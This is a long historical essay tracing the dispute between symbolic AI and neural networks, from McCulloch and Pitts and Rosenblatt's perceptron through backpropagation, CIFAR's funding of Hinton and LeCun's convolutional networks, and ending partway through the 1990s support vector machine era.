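# The Canadian neural network researchers: how a minority in AI proved right, and what that says about their warnings

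## Neural networks, symbolic AI and the split between them, 1943–1980

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strength of each connection, called its weight. Nearly every prominent AI system today is a neural network, but for long periods most AI researchers thought the approach had no future. From the 1980s to 2012, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New Jersey and New York, and a small group of colleagues and students kept working on it, and they turned out to be right. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, while LeCun, who has the same record, says it will not. How much does having been right about neural networks count as evidence about catastrophe?

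What the group's success implies about their warnings depends partly on what they were right about and who disagreed with them. Overturning a mathematical refutation shows a different kind of judgement from holding on until computers get fast enough. Determining which of these happened requires going back to a dispute of the 1950s and 1960s that was over before any of the three began a research career.

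### Two ways to read a digit

Suppose a machine has to identify a handwritten digit on an envelope. A researcher in the symbolic tradition starts from what people know about digits, such as that a seven is a horizontal stroke with a second stroke running down from its right-hand end. She writes a program that finds strokes, loops and junctions in the image, represents each by a symbol, and applies rules such as "if there is one closed loop and a stroke runs down from its right side, the digit is a nine". When somebody leaves a gap in the loop and the program mistakes the nine for a four, she adds another rule. Anyone can read the program's rules, because a person wrote them all. Symbolic AI is the attempt to build intelligence in general this way, from explicit symbols, rules and logical inference.

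Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units that learn. To recognize digits, a connectionist divides each image into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and feeds the darkness of each square into a network with ten output units, one for each digit. Every output unit multiplies each of its 400 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the unit with the highest total gives the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. The connectionist then shows the network thousands of digits labeled with the correct answer, without writing a description of any digit. After each mistake, a fixed procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. The trained network's ability to recognize digits is stored in its 4,000 weights, and nobody could easily read a rule for nines out of them.

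The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for learning, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly activates the other. The name "artificial intelligence" came a few years later. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky chose it to break with this line of work, according to *Neurons Spike Back*, a social history of the two schools by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018). The break cannot have been that clean at the start, because the funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which launched the name, listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and Minsky was invited because of his early work on them, as the historian Thomas Haigh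 points out in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave symbolic AI its theory. As their critic Dreyfus (1988) summarised it, they proposed that the brain and a suitably programmed digital computer, despite their different physical structures, share a functional description at some level of abstraction, where both manipulate symbols. Anyone who accepts this can study thought without studying neurons, much as a programmer can ignore transistors.

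### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the best-known early learning machine in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His Mark I Perceptron had a "retina" of 400 photocells, 512 intermediate units called association units, and eight output units. Each association unit took signals from at most 40 of the photocells, through wiring that never changed. The adjustable weights lay between the association units and the outputs. They were potentiometers, and electric motors turned them during training. (Cardon and colleagues put the learning in the intermediate layers. The detailed account in Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis built on interviews with the participants, has the input wiring fixed, and the learning rule works only for connections that end at an output.)

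The rule is short. Call the signals reaching an output unit x₁, x₂ and so on, their weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the unit's threshold θ. The unit gives 1 if the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. After each training example:

- if the answer was right, nothing changes;
- if the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, every weight on an active input goes up by a small step and θ comes down by the same step;
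- if it gave 1 and should have given 0, those weights come down and θ goes up.

Rosenblatt conjectured, and mathematicians proved, that if any setting of the weights handles all the training examples correctly, this procedure reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx, did not believe the claim at first. He told an interviewer that once he accepted it, he began to "worry about what such a machine could not do". His concern was reasonable, because the theorem applies only when a correct setting exists.

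Rosenblatt's publicity did not help his standing with colleagues. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected to have a machine in about a year that would recognise its surroundings without human training. Olazaran collected what other researchers said of Rosenblatt afterwards. One called him "a press agent's dream", and others were harsher.

### What one layer cannot do

The simplest task beyond a single layer of adjustable weights is "exclusive or", usually written XOR. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must give 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the four cases impose four conditions:

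1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition makes θ zero or positive, so 2θ is at least as large as θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. The fourth condition requires the opposite. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and XOR groups each corner with the one diagonally opposite. A single unit can only divide the square with one straight line, which cannot separate the two diagonal pairs.

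Adding one unit between input and output, called a hidden unit, solves this problem. In Olazaran's network, the hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit also receives both inputs with weight 1, receives the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
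|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew this kind of solution by the early 1960s. They could choose the weights by hand for a toy problem, but they had no good way to make a large network learn them. Rosenblatt's rule works only for a unit whose correct output is known, and the training examples don't give the correct output for the hidden unit. Backpropagation, which later solved this problem, became widely known only in 1986.

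Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at MIT, spent much of the 1960s turning such worries into theorems, which they published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The book proved something more general and more qualified than the claim it is often remembered for, that perceptrons cannot compute XOR. A real perceptron could compute XOR on two points of its retina if one of its association units received input from both. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the retina a single association unit must be connected to for a given task. They required this amount to stay small, because a unit connected to the whole retina could do the whole task by itself.

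They proved that deciding whether the number of dark points is odd or even, a problem called parity (XOR is the two-point case), requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. No unit in the Mark I was connected to more than a tenth of the retina. They also proved that for connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points that some units must be connected to grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need connections to many hundreds of points.

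One of their arguments about connectedness repeats the XOR contradiction on a larger scale. Each association unit takes input from only a small disc, and the figure is too long for any unit to cover both ends. The figure starts in two pieces. A change at either end alone joins them, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. S is the amount by which the perceptron's weighted sum exceeds its threshold for the original figure, and a and b are the amounts that the left and right changes add. Because no unit covers both ends, making both changes adds a + b. To exceed its threshold only when the figure is connected, the perceptron needs S ≤ 0, S + a > 0, S + b > 0 and S + a + b ≤ 0. The first two conditions make a positive, and S + b is already above zero, so S + a + b must be above zero too, which contradicts the fourth condition.

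All of this concerns networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several such layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful convergence theorem for the many-layered machine.

The people who built such machines were unimpressed. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. He added that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that the book defined perceptrons so narrowly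 that its results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been building. Both men had an interest in defending their work, but they were right that the theorems covered only one layer. Neither could yet point to a method for training networks with more layers.

### How the argument ended

Olazaran argues that the usual account, in which *Perceptrons* refuted neural networks and so ended the field, is a product of the symbolic side's victory. That side's reading of the book became accepted fact, and later researchers learned it without knowing it had been disputed. By 1976 Newell and Simon could cite "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own hypothesis, and Haigh found that AI textbooks of the 1980s had dropped neural networks altogether.

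The dates support Olazaran. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had been building a neural network machine called Minos, but after its funding ran out in 1966, the group turned to symbolic AI and a mobile robot named Shakey. Widrow had already taken his methods into signal processing for antennas and telephone lines. Two of the three main American projects had left the field some years before *Perceptrons* appeared, though Minsky's objections had been circulating at conferences since the late 1950s and may well have led them to leave sooner.

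Symbolic AI also had more money. Rosenblatt's main and perhaps only sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, one of its programme managers. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. When the SRI group sought ARPA money for Shakey, it needed up to two years to win over people who disliked perceptrons and knew the group's past. Rosenblatt kept working on a seeing, hearing and speaking perceptron until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

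In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, and that he had wanted to stop funds going into misleading applications. He also maintained that over half the book reported things perceptrons can do, and that a field obsessed with universal mechanisms had treated it as proof that all neural networks were bad. By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, which gave him reason to be conciliatory. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had said of the thousands of papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those".

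Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought the work would have stalled anyway. He told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s because the hardware to build it properly did not exist. Yovits was defending his own old decision, but Olazaran's material also supports his view. Widrow did not accept Minsky's arguments, yet he still left after years without a satisfactory way to train several layers. Olazaran also works within a school of sociology that holds, as a principle, that technical superiority is the result of a settled controversy and never its cause. He would have concluded that nothing in the book was intrinsically compelling whatever it contained, but the theorems are compelling about the machines they cover. His evidence on dates and money does not depend on that principle.

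Neural network research would probably have slowed down anyway, because researchers lacked a training method and computing power. Competition for funds and the reputation of *Perceptrons* probably turned that slowdown into near-abandonment. If so, most AI researchers had good reason to doubt neural networks in 1970, but much less reason to treat the question as closed.

The story that neural network research was unjustly killed was also useful to the other side. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) lists Papert among the tellers of the standard history, but also Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural network researcher, and the Dreyfus brothers, who were critics of symbolic AI. Papert mocked the story as a version of Snow White, in which a few faithful researchers tend the sleeping princess until the world changes its mind. People now tell a similar story about the researchers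 in Toronto and Montreal.

### Why three universities led

Symbolic AI was centred at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon because its founders worked there and attracted funding. Minsky and Papert were at MIT, McCarthy at Stanford, and Newell and Simon at Carnegie Mellon. Cardon and colleagues report that these three universities received 75% of ARPA and Air Force spending on AI research between 1964 and 1974, with steady support from Joseph Licklider at ARPA. The grants gave them access to large computers, which few other researchers had. Symbolic programs ran on ordinary digital machines, which improved every year, while the perceptron and its relatives were partly analogue devices that had to be built. Students spread the approach to other institutions, as when SRI hired Minsky's student Bertram Raphael. The founders also gained prestige. Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*,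 in Communications of the ACM, that Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

Neural network research survived in psychology, physics and electrical engineering. Many of the people working on pattern recognition had never thought of themselves as doing AI, and AI researchers had redefined their field to exclude them, so "minority in AI" is an awkward description of them.

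### Three downturns that histories run together

An "AI winter" is a period of reduced funding and interest, and the phrase hides the question of whose funding fell.

Neural network research lost almost all its support in the 1970s. Scholars disagree about whether symbolic AI suffered too. Cardon and colleagues describe an AI winter that hit both schools, and cite the end of military money for Shakey and the hostile Lighthill report of 1973 in Britain. Haigh counters that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. He told TWiT, a podcast network, that there was a funding "frost" at the elite laboratories while the field as a whole kept expanding. Both accounts can be true, because membership can grow while funding falls. Neural networks had no share in the growth in either account.

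The slump that began in the late 1980s was a crisis of symbolic AI, so it mainly hurt the rivals of Hinton's group. Companies had rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists, and the market collapsed when the programs proved complicated to maintain and limited in what they could do. Haigh calls this the real AI winter and, in another column for Communications of the ACM, says it lasted two decades. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell to its lowest point around 1999. Hinton and two colleagues published their paper on backpropagation in 1986, and a new annual conference on neural networks started the following year. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in symbolic methods made room for this revival of neural networks.

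Neural networks went out of favour a second time in the mid-1990s. Cardon and colleagues date this downturn from 1995 to 2007, when institutional support was rare, conferences rejected neural network papers, and most machine learning researchers preferred newer methods such as support vector machines. Opponents of neural networks were now mostly statisticians and other specialists in learning from data, who had no stake in symbolic AI. The Canadian group's reputation for persistence comes mainly from this period.

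### Counting the two camps

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the split. In February 2018 they collected three sets of publications from Web of Science, a database of academic papers: 27,656 that mention "artificial intelligence", 65,522 that match a list of symbolic terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", and 106,278 that match connectionist terms such as "perceptron", "Boltzmann machine" and "deep learning".

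From the first set they took the 100 most cited authors and linked those who were regularly cited in the same papers. An algorithm that finds densely linked groups then divided the authors into two communities. One includes Hinton, LeCun and the psychologist David Rumelhart, and the other includes McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. The division is between learning from data and reasoning with rules, so it does not quite separate neural networks from everything else. Vladimir Vapnik, whose support vector machines displaced neural networks in the 1990s, is in Hinton's community. Hubert Dreyfus, who spent decades attacking symbolic AI, is grouped with its founders because co-citation links authors who are discussed together, whether or not they agree.

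The researchers used the other two sets to chart the balance between connectionist and symbolic work from 1935 to 2005. They compared the number of works that each set cites, adjusting for the overall growth of publishing. Connectionist work leads in the early years. Symbolic work overtakes it during the 1960s and stays ahead until the early 1990s, and connectionist work leads again from the mid-1990s.

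That last turn seems at odds with the same article's account of rejected papers after 1995. The chart starts before either school existed and ends well before 2018, so it seems to plot each work by publication date and count its later citations. A neglected 1998 paper that thousands of deep learning researchers cited after 2012 would then raise the connectionist line for 1998. If so, the chart is a poor guide to what researchers thought in the 1990s. It may also overstate connectionism's influence in the 1940s, since deep learning papers still cite McCulloch and Pitts. For the early decades, Papert (1991), who belonged to the opposing camp, offers separate evidence. He recalled in *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991* that when he first knew the field, the biological approach was "definitely dominant" and hardly anyone had thought of the other.

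## Backpropagation and the move to Canada, 1982–1995

Geoffrey Hinton joined the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982, after a psychology degree at Cambridge and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. *Mr. Robot*, a Toronto Life profile (Onstad, 2018), reports that his supervisor in Edinburgh told him every week that he was wasting his time on neural networks. Researchers still had no practical rule for correcting the weights that lead into hidden units, the problem that had stopped Rosenblatt and Widrow.

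Hinton's first method for training hidden units was the Boltzmann machine, which he developed between 1983 and 1985 with Terrence Sejnowski and others. Its units switched on and off partly at random, every connection had to have the same strength in both directions, and the network had to settle into equilibrium in two separate phases before each weight update. Backpropagation has none of these requirements. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought it to wide attention in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page paper in Nature, and nearly every neural network in use is still trained with backpropagation.

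### One correction, step by step

A simple way to train a hidden weight is to change it slightly, run the examples again, and keep the change if the network does better. Slides from the University of Toronto describe this as inefficient. A network with a million weights would need a million runs through the examples to try each weight once. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, using one pass forward through the network and one pass back. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer chapter of the same year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out that the backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward one.

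The method required a different kind of unit. Rosenblatt's units jump from 0 to 1 when their weighted sum passes a threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which direction would improve it. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly. For a weighted sum x, the output is y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 0 for large negative sums, 0.5 when the sum is zero and close to 1 for large positive sums. The slope of this curve is y(1 − y). Widrow and a co-author later wrote, in a passage that Olazaran quotes, that the technique "seems simple" in retrospect, but that it never occurred to the researchers of the 1960s because they worked almost entirely with abrupt units.

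The rest follows from the chain rule of calculus: when one quantity affects another through several steps, the overall effect is the product of the effects at each step. A weight w on the connection from a hidden unit to the output unit changes the output unit's sum, the sum changes its output, and the output changes the error. Call the hidden unit's output h, the network's output y, the target t, and the error E = ½(t − y)². Multiplying the three effects gives

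∂E/∂w = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × h

The first two factors, without the minus sign, form the output unit's error signal, (t − y) × y(1 − y). A hidden unit has no target and affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its error signal is calculated from theirs. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection to that unit, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's slope, h(1 − h). In a deeper network, it repeats this calculation backwards, one layer at a time.

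This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. The training example is one of the four XOR cases, with inputs 1 and 0, for which the correct output is 1. Rumelhart and his colleagues typically set such targets at 0.9, because a smooth unit could reach 1 only with infinitely large weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the units have no biases (adjustable constants that act as thresholds). The starting weights are arbitrary, and the figures are rounded.

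1. The forward pass computes each unit's output in turn. A's sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.3) × 0 = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.622. B's sum is −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = −0.4, which gives 0.401. The output unit's sum is 0.6 × 0.622 − 0.5 × 0.401 = 0.173, which gives 0.543.
2. The output is 0.9 − 0.543 = 0.357 below the target, so the error is ½ × 0.357² = 0.0637.
3. The backward pass starts at the output unit, whose error signal is 0.357 × (0.543 × 0.457) = 0.0886. A's error signal is 0.0886 × 0.6 × (0.622 × 0.378) = 0.0125. B's is 0.0886 × (−0.5) × (0.401 × 0.599) = −0.0106.
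4. Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit that the connection leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from, times a learning rate that sets the size of the steps. The learning rate here is 1.

| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 0.5 | 0.0125 × 1 | 0.5125 |
| Second input to A | −0.3 | 0.0125 × 0 | −0.3 |
| First input to B | −0.4 | −0.0106 × 1 | −0.4106 |
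| Second input to B | 0.2 | −0.0106 × 0 | 0.2 |
| A to output | 0.6 | 0.0886 × 0.622 | 0.6551 |
| B to output | −0.5 | 0.0886 × 0.401 | −0.4645 |

With the new weights, the same example gives an output of 0.556, and the error falls from 0.0637 to 0.0592. B was lowering the output, so its error signal is negative, and the update reduces B's output and weakens its connection to the output unit. The second input was 0, so its weights didn't contribute to the error and don't change.

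For the Nature paper, Rumelhart and his colleagues added up the changes over all the training examples before altering any weight. They also added a fraction of the previous change to each new one, so that steps in a consistent direction grew larger.

### What the hidden units came to represent

The Nature paper is mostly about what hidden units learn to detect. In one experiment, a network had to report whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, was symmetrical about its middle. A network without hidden units can't do this, because a single input is no evidence either way. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network had found a solution that nobody had designed, using two hidden units. In each of them, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio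 1:2:4, which gives every possible half-row a different total, so no other row cancels out.

The other main experiment used family relationships, a subject that suits symbolic AI well. Rumelhart and his colleagues drew two family trees of the same shape, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italians, and turned them into 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship such as "aunt", and a second person. Given the first two items, the network had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or age. These 24 units fed six hidden units. After 1,500 training sweeps through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also correctly completed the four facts it had not been trained on.

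The test covered only four facts, and the two trees had the same shape, which helped the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. But the experiment showed that a network could discover useful categories, such as "generation", that a symbolic programmer would have had to supply by hand.

### A disagreement about scale

Backpropagation adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote in Nature that this rarely did much harm. They had found bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections opened paths around the barriers. In their chapter, they went further and claimed that the method "leads to solutions in virtually every case" and that Minsky and Papert's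 pessimism about networks with several layers had been misplaced.

Minsky and Papert replied in 1988. Olazaran quotes their warning that such methods, which they called hill-climbing, had "almost always" become impractical on larger and more complex problems. Papert dismissed the evidence as "toy-sized problems". Minsky told Olazaran that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult.

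The two sides agreed on the mathematics, including the absence of any guarantee. They disagreed about whether a method that had worked on 64 rows and 104 facts would still work on problems of useful size, and in 1988 neither could settle that. Hinton's side forecast that it would, based on small experiments and the belief that the brain must learn in some broadly similar way. The forecast came true, which vindicated their judgement about how the method would scale but did not refute Minsky and Papert's theorems about single-layer perceptrons, which were still correct.

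### Others who had the idea

Backpropagation was not a Canadian discovery. Rumelhart and Williams worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Hinton was in Pittsburgh. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, he named Rumelhart as one of his two main mentors, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

Others had reached the idea, or parts of it, earlier. Rosenblatt wrote of a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, though he had no quantitative theory for it. Control engineers, including Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho in 1969, published closely related methods. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent technique for his 1974 Harvard doctorate. David Parker in the United States and LeCun, then a doctoral student in France, published similar methods in 1985, and the Nature paper credits both.

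Werbos's experience shows the harm in treating the question as closed. He told Olazaran that in 1970 or 1971 he had taken the idea to Minsky as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky had sent him away. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered the idea and had thought it trivial and impractical. Werbos's thesis committee was no more enthusiastic about neural networks, so he applied his method to forecasting nationalism instead. Slow computers don't fully explain the delay, since Papert himself wrote that the demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism of the new work, but it also suggests that lack of interest had held back at least the small experiments.

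### Why Hinton left Pittsburgh

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, by most accounts mainly for political reasons. The Department of Defense paid for most American AI research, and he objected to military uses of AI. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, mentions Hinton's opposition to computer scientists' involvement in "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Onstad adds that Hinton and his wife Ros planned to adopt two children from South America and did not want to raise them in a country that was intervening in Central America.

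Canada also offered Hinton research funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, pays selected researchers to work and meet across institutions. In Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, a CIFAR publication, Hinton says he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship", which let him do research alongside his teaching. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), a federal agency, gave him grants. "It's not very much money," he told Global News, "but they give it for basic curiosity driven research". In the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he says this money did far more to revolutionise AI than funding aimed at short-term industrial relevance.

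A lack of American support for neural networks was not among Hinton's reasons for moving to Canada in 1987. He had a post at one of the three leading AI universities, and the Nature paper acknowledges money from the Office of Naval Research, which had once backed Rosenblatt. Canada gave him freedom from military funding and more time for research.

Hinton was concerned about the uses of AI more than 30 years before he began warning of catastrophe, and he moved to Canada partly for that reason. In 1987, however, he was worried about armies and governments, and the idea of machines escaping human control came much later.

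### What Canada had chosen to fund

CIFAR opened in 1982 under its first president, Fraser Mustard, and the following year launched its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society. In its timeline, CIFAR credits the programme's researchers with a decade of contributions to computer vision and knowledge representation. Knowledge representation, which expresses facts in symbols so that a program can reason about them, is a core part of symbolic AI.

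The programme's other commitments don't suggest a bet on neural networks either. In 1982 CIFAR's research council discussed a programme on "neuroscience and vision, sensory perception and robotics". The institute's first senior fellow was a neurologist, William Tatton, and one of its first three donors was Spar Aerospace. In 1985 Mustard told the House of Commons that AI and robotics research would be vital to the space station project and would benefit the economy. In 1987, the year Hinton arrived, the programme helped set up Precarn, a network meant to bring university AI research to companies. All this makes it hard to see the institute as driven purely by curiosity, though Hinton seems to have been free to pursue the research he wanted.

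CIFAR's timeline also places Hinton in the programme's "first cohort" in 1983, when he was at Carnegie Mellon. CIFAR's own announcement, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), gives 1987 as the year he joined. The difference is important because the earlier date makes neural networks look like part of the original plan. CIFAR did not have a programme built around Hinton's approach until 2004.

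The same recruitment drive brought Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, both specialists in knowledge representation, to Toronto. Graeme Hirst, a computer scientist who worked alongside them, recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that the two "believed, [along] with many other people, that logical systems were the way to go", and that they made the university a leader in the field. He describes Hinton as "surprisingly dogged in working against the majority view", so Hinton was in a minority in Toronto too.

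CIFAR seems to have been backing good researchers rather than a particular approach to AI. Sheila McIlraith, who took her doctorate under Reiter and is now a professor at Toronto, describes Mustard's policy as hiring excellent people and letting them get on with their work. She and Hirst were speaking decades later, for an organisation that promotes investment in the Toronto region, but their account fits the evidence better than CIFAR's own suggestion, in Do, that the institute "saw a different future" as Hinton did. If CIFAR had foreseen the success of neural networks, it would hardly have put so much into logic.

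CIFAR deserves credit for supporting a researcher whose approach most of his colleagues doubted. But its support isn't independent evidence that an informed observer could have known in 1987 that he was right. An institute that backs able people with incompatible ideas has a good chance of backing somebody who turns out to be right, and anniversary histories contain little about the others.

Hinton stayed with neural networks. In a 1992 article for Scientific American, which Sandusky quotes, he predicted that research on learning in artificial networks would eventually "converge on the methods discovered by evolution". He expected this to help explain a lot of data about the brain and make many new applications possible.

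### How LeCun and Bengio joined him

LeCun spent only one year of his early career in Canada, as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto. He arrived in 1987 and joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory in New Jersey, in 1988.

Bengio was the only one of the three to train in Canada. He took his degrees at McGill University in Montreal, finishing with a doctorate in 1991, and did postdoctoral work at MIT with Michael Jordan and then at Bell Labs, where LeCun was working. He joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. By then Hinton had links to both men, and LeCun and Bengio had worked together, largely in New Jersey. The three became a "Canadian" group mainly through later events.

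### Neural networks at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon

As Haigh writes, neural networks revived largely outside the elite AI community at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but all three universities employed prominent neural network researchers.

Hinton worked for five years in the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, the home of Newell and Simon. While there, he and David Plaut used backpropagation to train a network that learned filters for telling apart, against background noise, patterns like formants, the bands of frequencies that distinguish one speech sound from another (Plaut and Hinton, 1987, *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*). The work continued at Carnegie Mellon after Hinton left. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a network there called ALVINN to steer a van from camera images by learning from a human driver.

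Rumelhart moved from San Diego to Stanford in 1987. (Haigh has him there in 1986, but the Nature paper gives his address as San Diego.) Michael Jordan, a former student of Rumelhart's, joined the MIT faculty in 1988 and worked on networks that learn sequences. Rumelhart was in psychology, and Jordan was in brain and cognitive sciences. Hinton's post in computer science was the exception. Researchers in different departments on the same campus often disagreed about neural networks, so a student at MIT or Stanford could hear opposite views.

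These researchers were not outcasts throughout the period, either. Haigh recalls that in 1994, when he was a student at Manchester, the head of the university's AI group described most of AI as "thrashing around", with perhaps three isolated successes, the most recent being neural networks. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published what became the standard AI textbook, with one of its 27 chapters on neural networks.

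Between the Nature paper and the mid-1990s, neural networks were a minority interest within AI, but the researchers working on them had conferences, jobs and a growing number of students. Onstad's summary, that Hinton spent 30 years on an idea most other scientists dismissed as nonsense, leaves out this period of popularity.

### Reading digits and cheques

The strongest practical case for neural networks in these years came from Bell Labs. A simple digit recogniser, like the one with 400 inputs and ten outputs described earlier, has a separate weight for every square of the image, so training it to associate a stroke in one place with a seven doesn't help it recognise the same stroke two squares to the left.

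LeCun dealt with this by changing how the units were connected, drawing on the neocognitron, a layered network that Kunihiko Fukushima had designed in Japan around 1980. In LeCun's convolutional network, each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, say 5 by 5 pixels, through 25 weights. Other units apply the same 25 weights to other patches, so together they act as a filter that slides across the image and responds wherever a certain feature appears, such as a horizontal edge. The layer has several of these filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their results, so it can respond to combinations of edges such as corners.

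Sharing weights greatly reduces how many must be learned. Fully connecting a 16 by 16 image to 64 hidden units takes 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights, while a shared filter takes 25. Backpropagation needs only a small adjustment to train shared weights, which Rumelhart and colleagues had described in 1986 for a different kind of network. The adjusted algorithm averages the corrections for all copies of a weight and applies the average to every copy.

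Pooling makes the network less sensitive to exact position. A pooling unit combines a filter's responses over a small neighbourhood, for example by averaging them, and passes on a single number. The next layer receives the rough location of a feature, so a slightly shifted or slanted digit produces nearly the same result. LeCun's first version instead applied its filters at every other position, and his group added average pooling soon afterwards.

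In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues reported training a network to read handwritten digits from ZIP codes on American mail. They trained it on 7,291 digits and tested it on another 2,007, of which it misread about 5%. Because the handwriting came from real mail, the result partly answered Papert's complaint about toy problems, although reading ten digits is still a narrow task. The network didn't learn everything from examples, because LeCun had built in his own knowledge that nearby pixels belong together and that a stroke means much the same wherever it appears.

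Bell Labs developed the technology further and worked on special chips for neural networks. Reading a cheque is harder than reading a single digit because the machine must also work out where one digit ends and the next begins. The network therefore became one part of a larger system, to which Bengio also contributed. Haigh reports that after successful field trials, NCR built the digit recognition technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

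## Out of favour again, and the Canadian programme of 2004

The Bell Labs department behind the cheque-reading network also produced the method that pushed neural networks out of fashion. Vladimir Vapnik, a mathematician from the Soviet Union, joined the department around 1990 and worked alongside LeCun. He and several colleagues developed the support vector machine, a classifier whose training always finds the best solution to its own optimisation problem. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik (1995) tested it on postal digits like those LeCun's network had learned to read. It misread 4.3% of the test digits, against 5.1% for LeCun's network. It had no built-in knowledge of images, and would have done equally well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way.

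### Opponents who also believed in learning

Symbolic AI had little to do with this defeat. Cardon and colleagues write that it was so weak by the early 1990s that researchers had almost stopped using the term. Several kinds of statistical methods had replaced symbolic AI.

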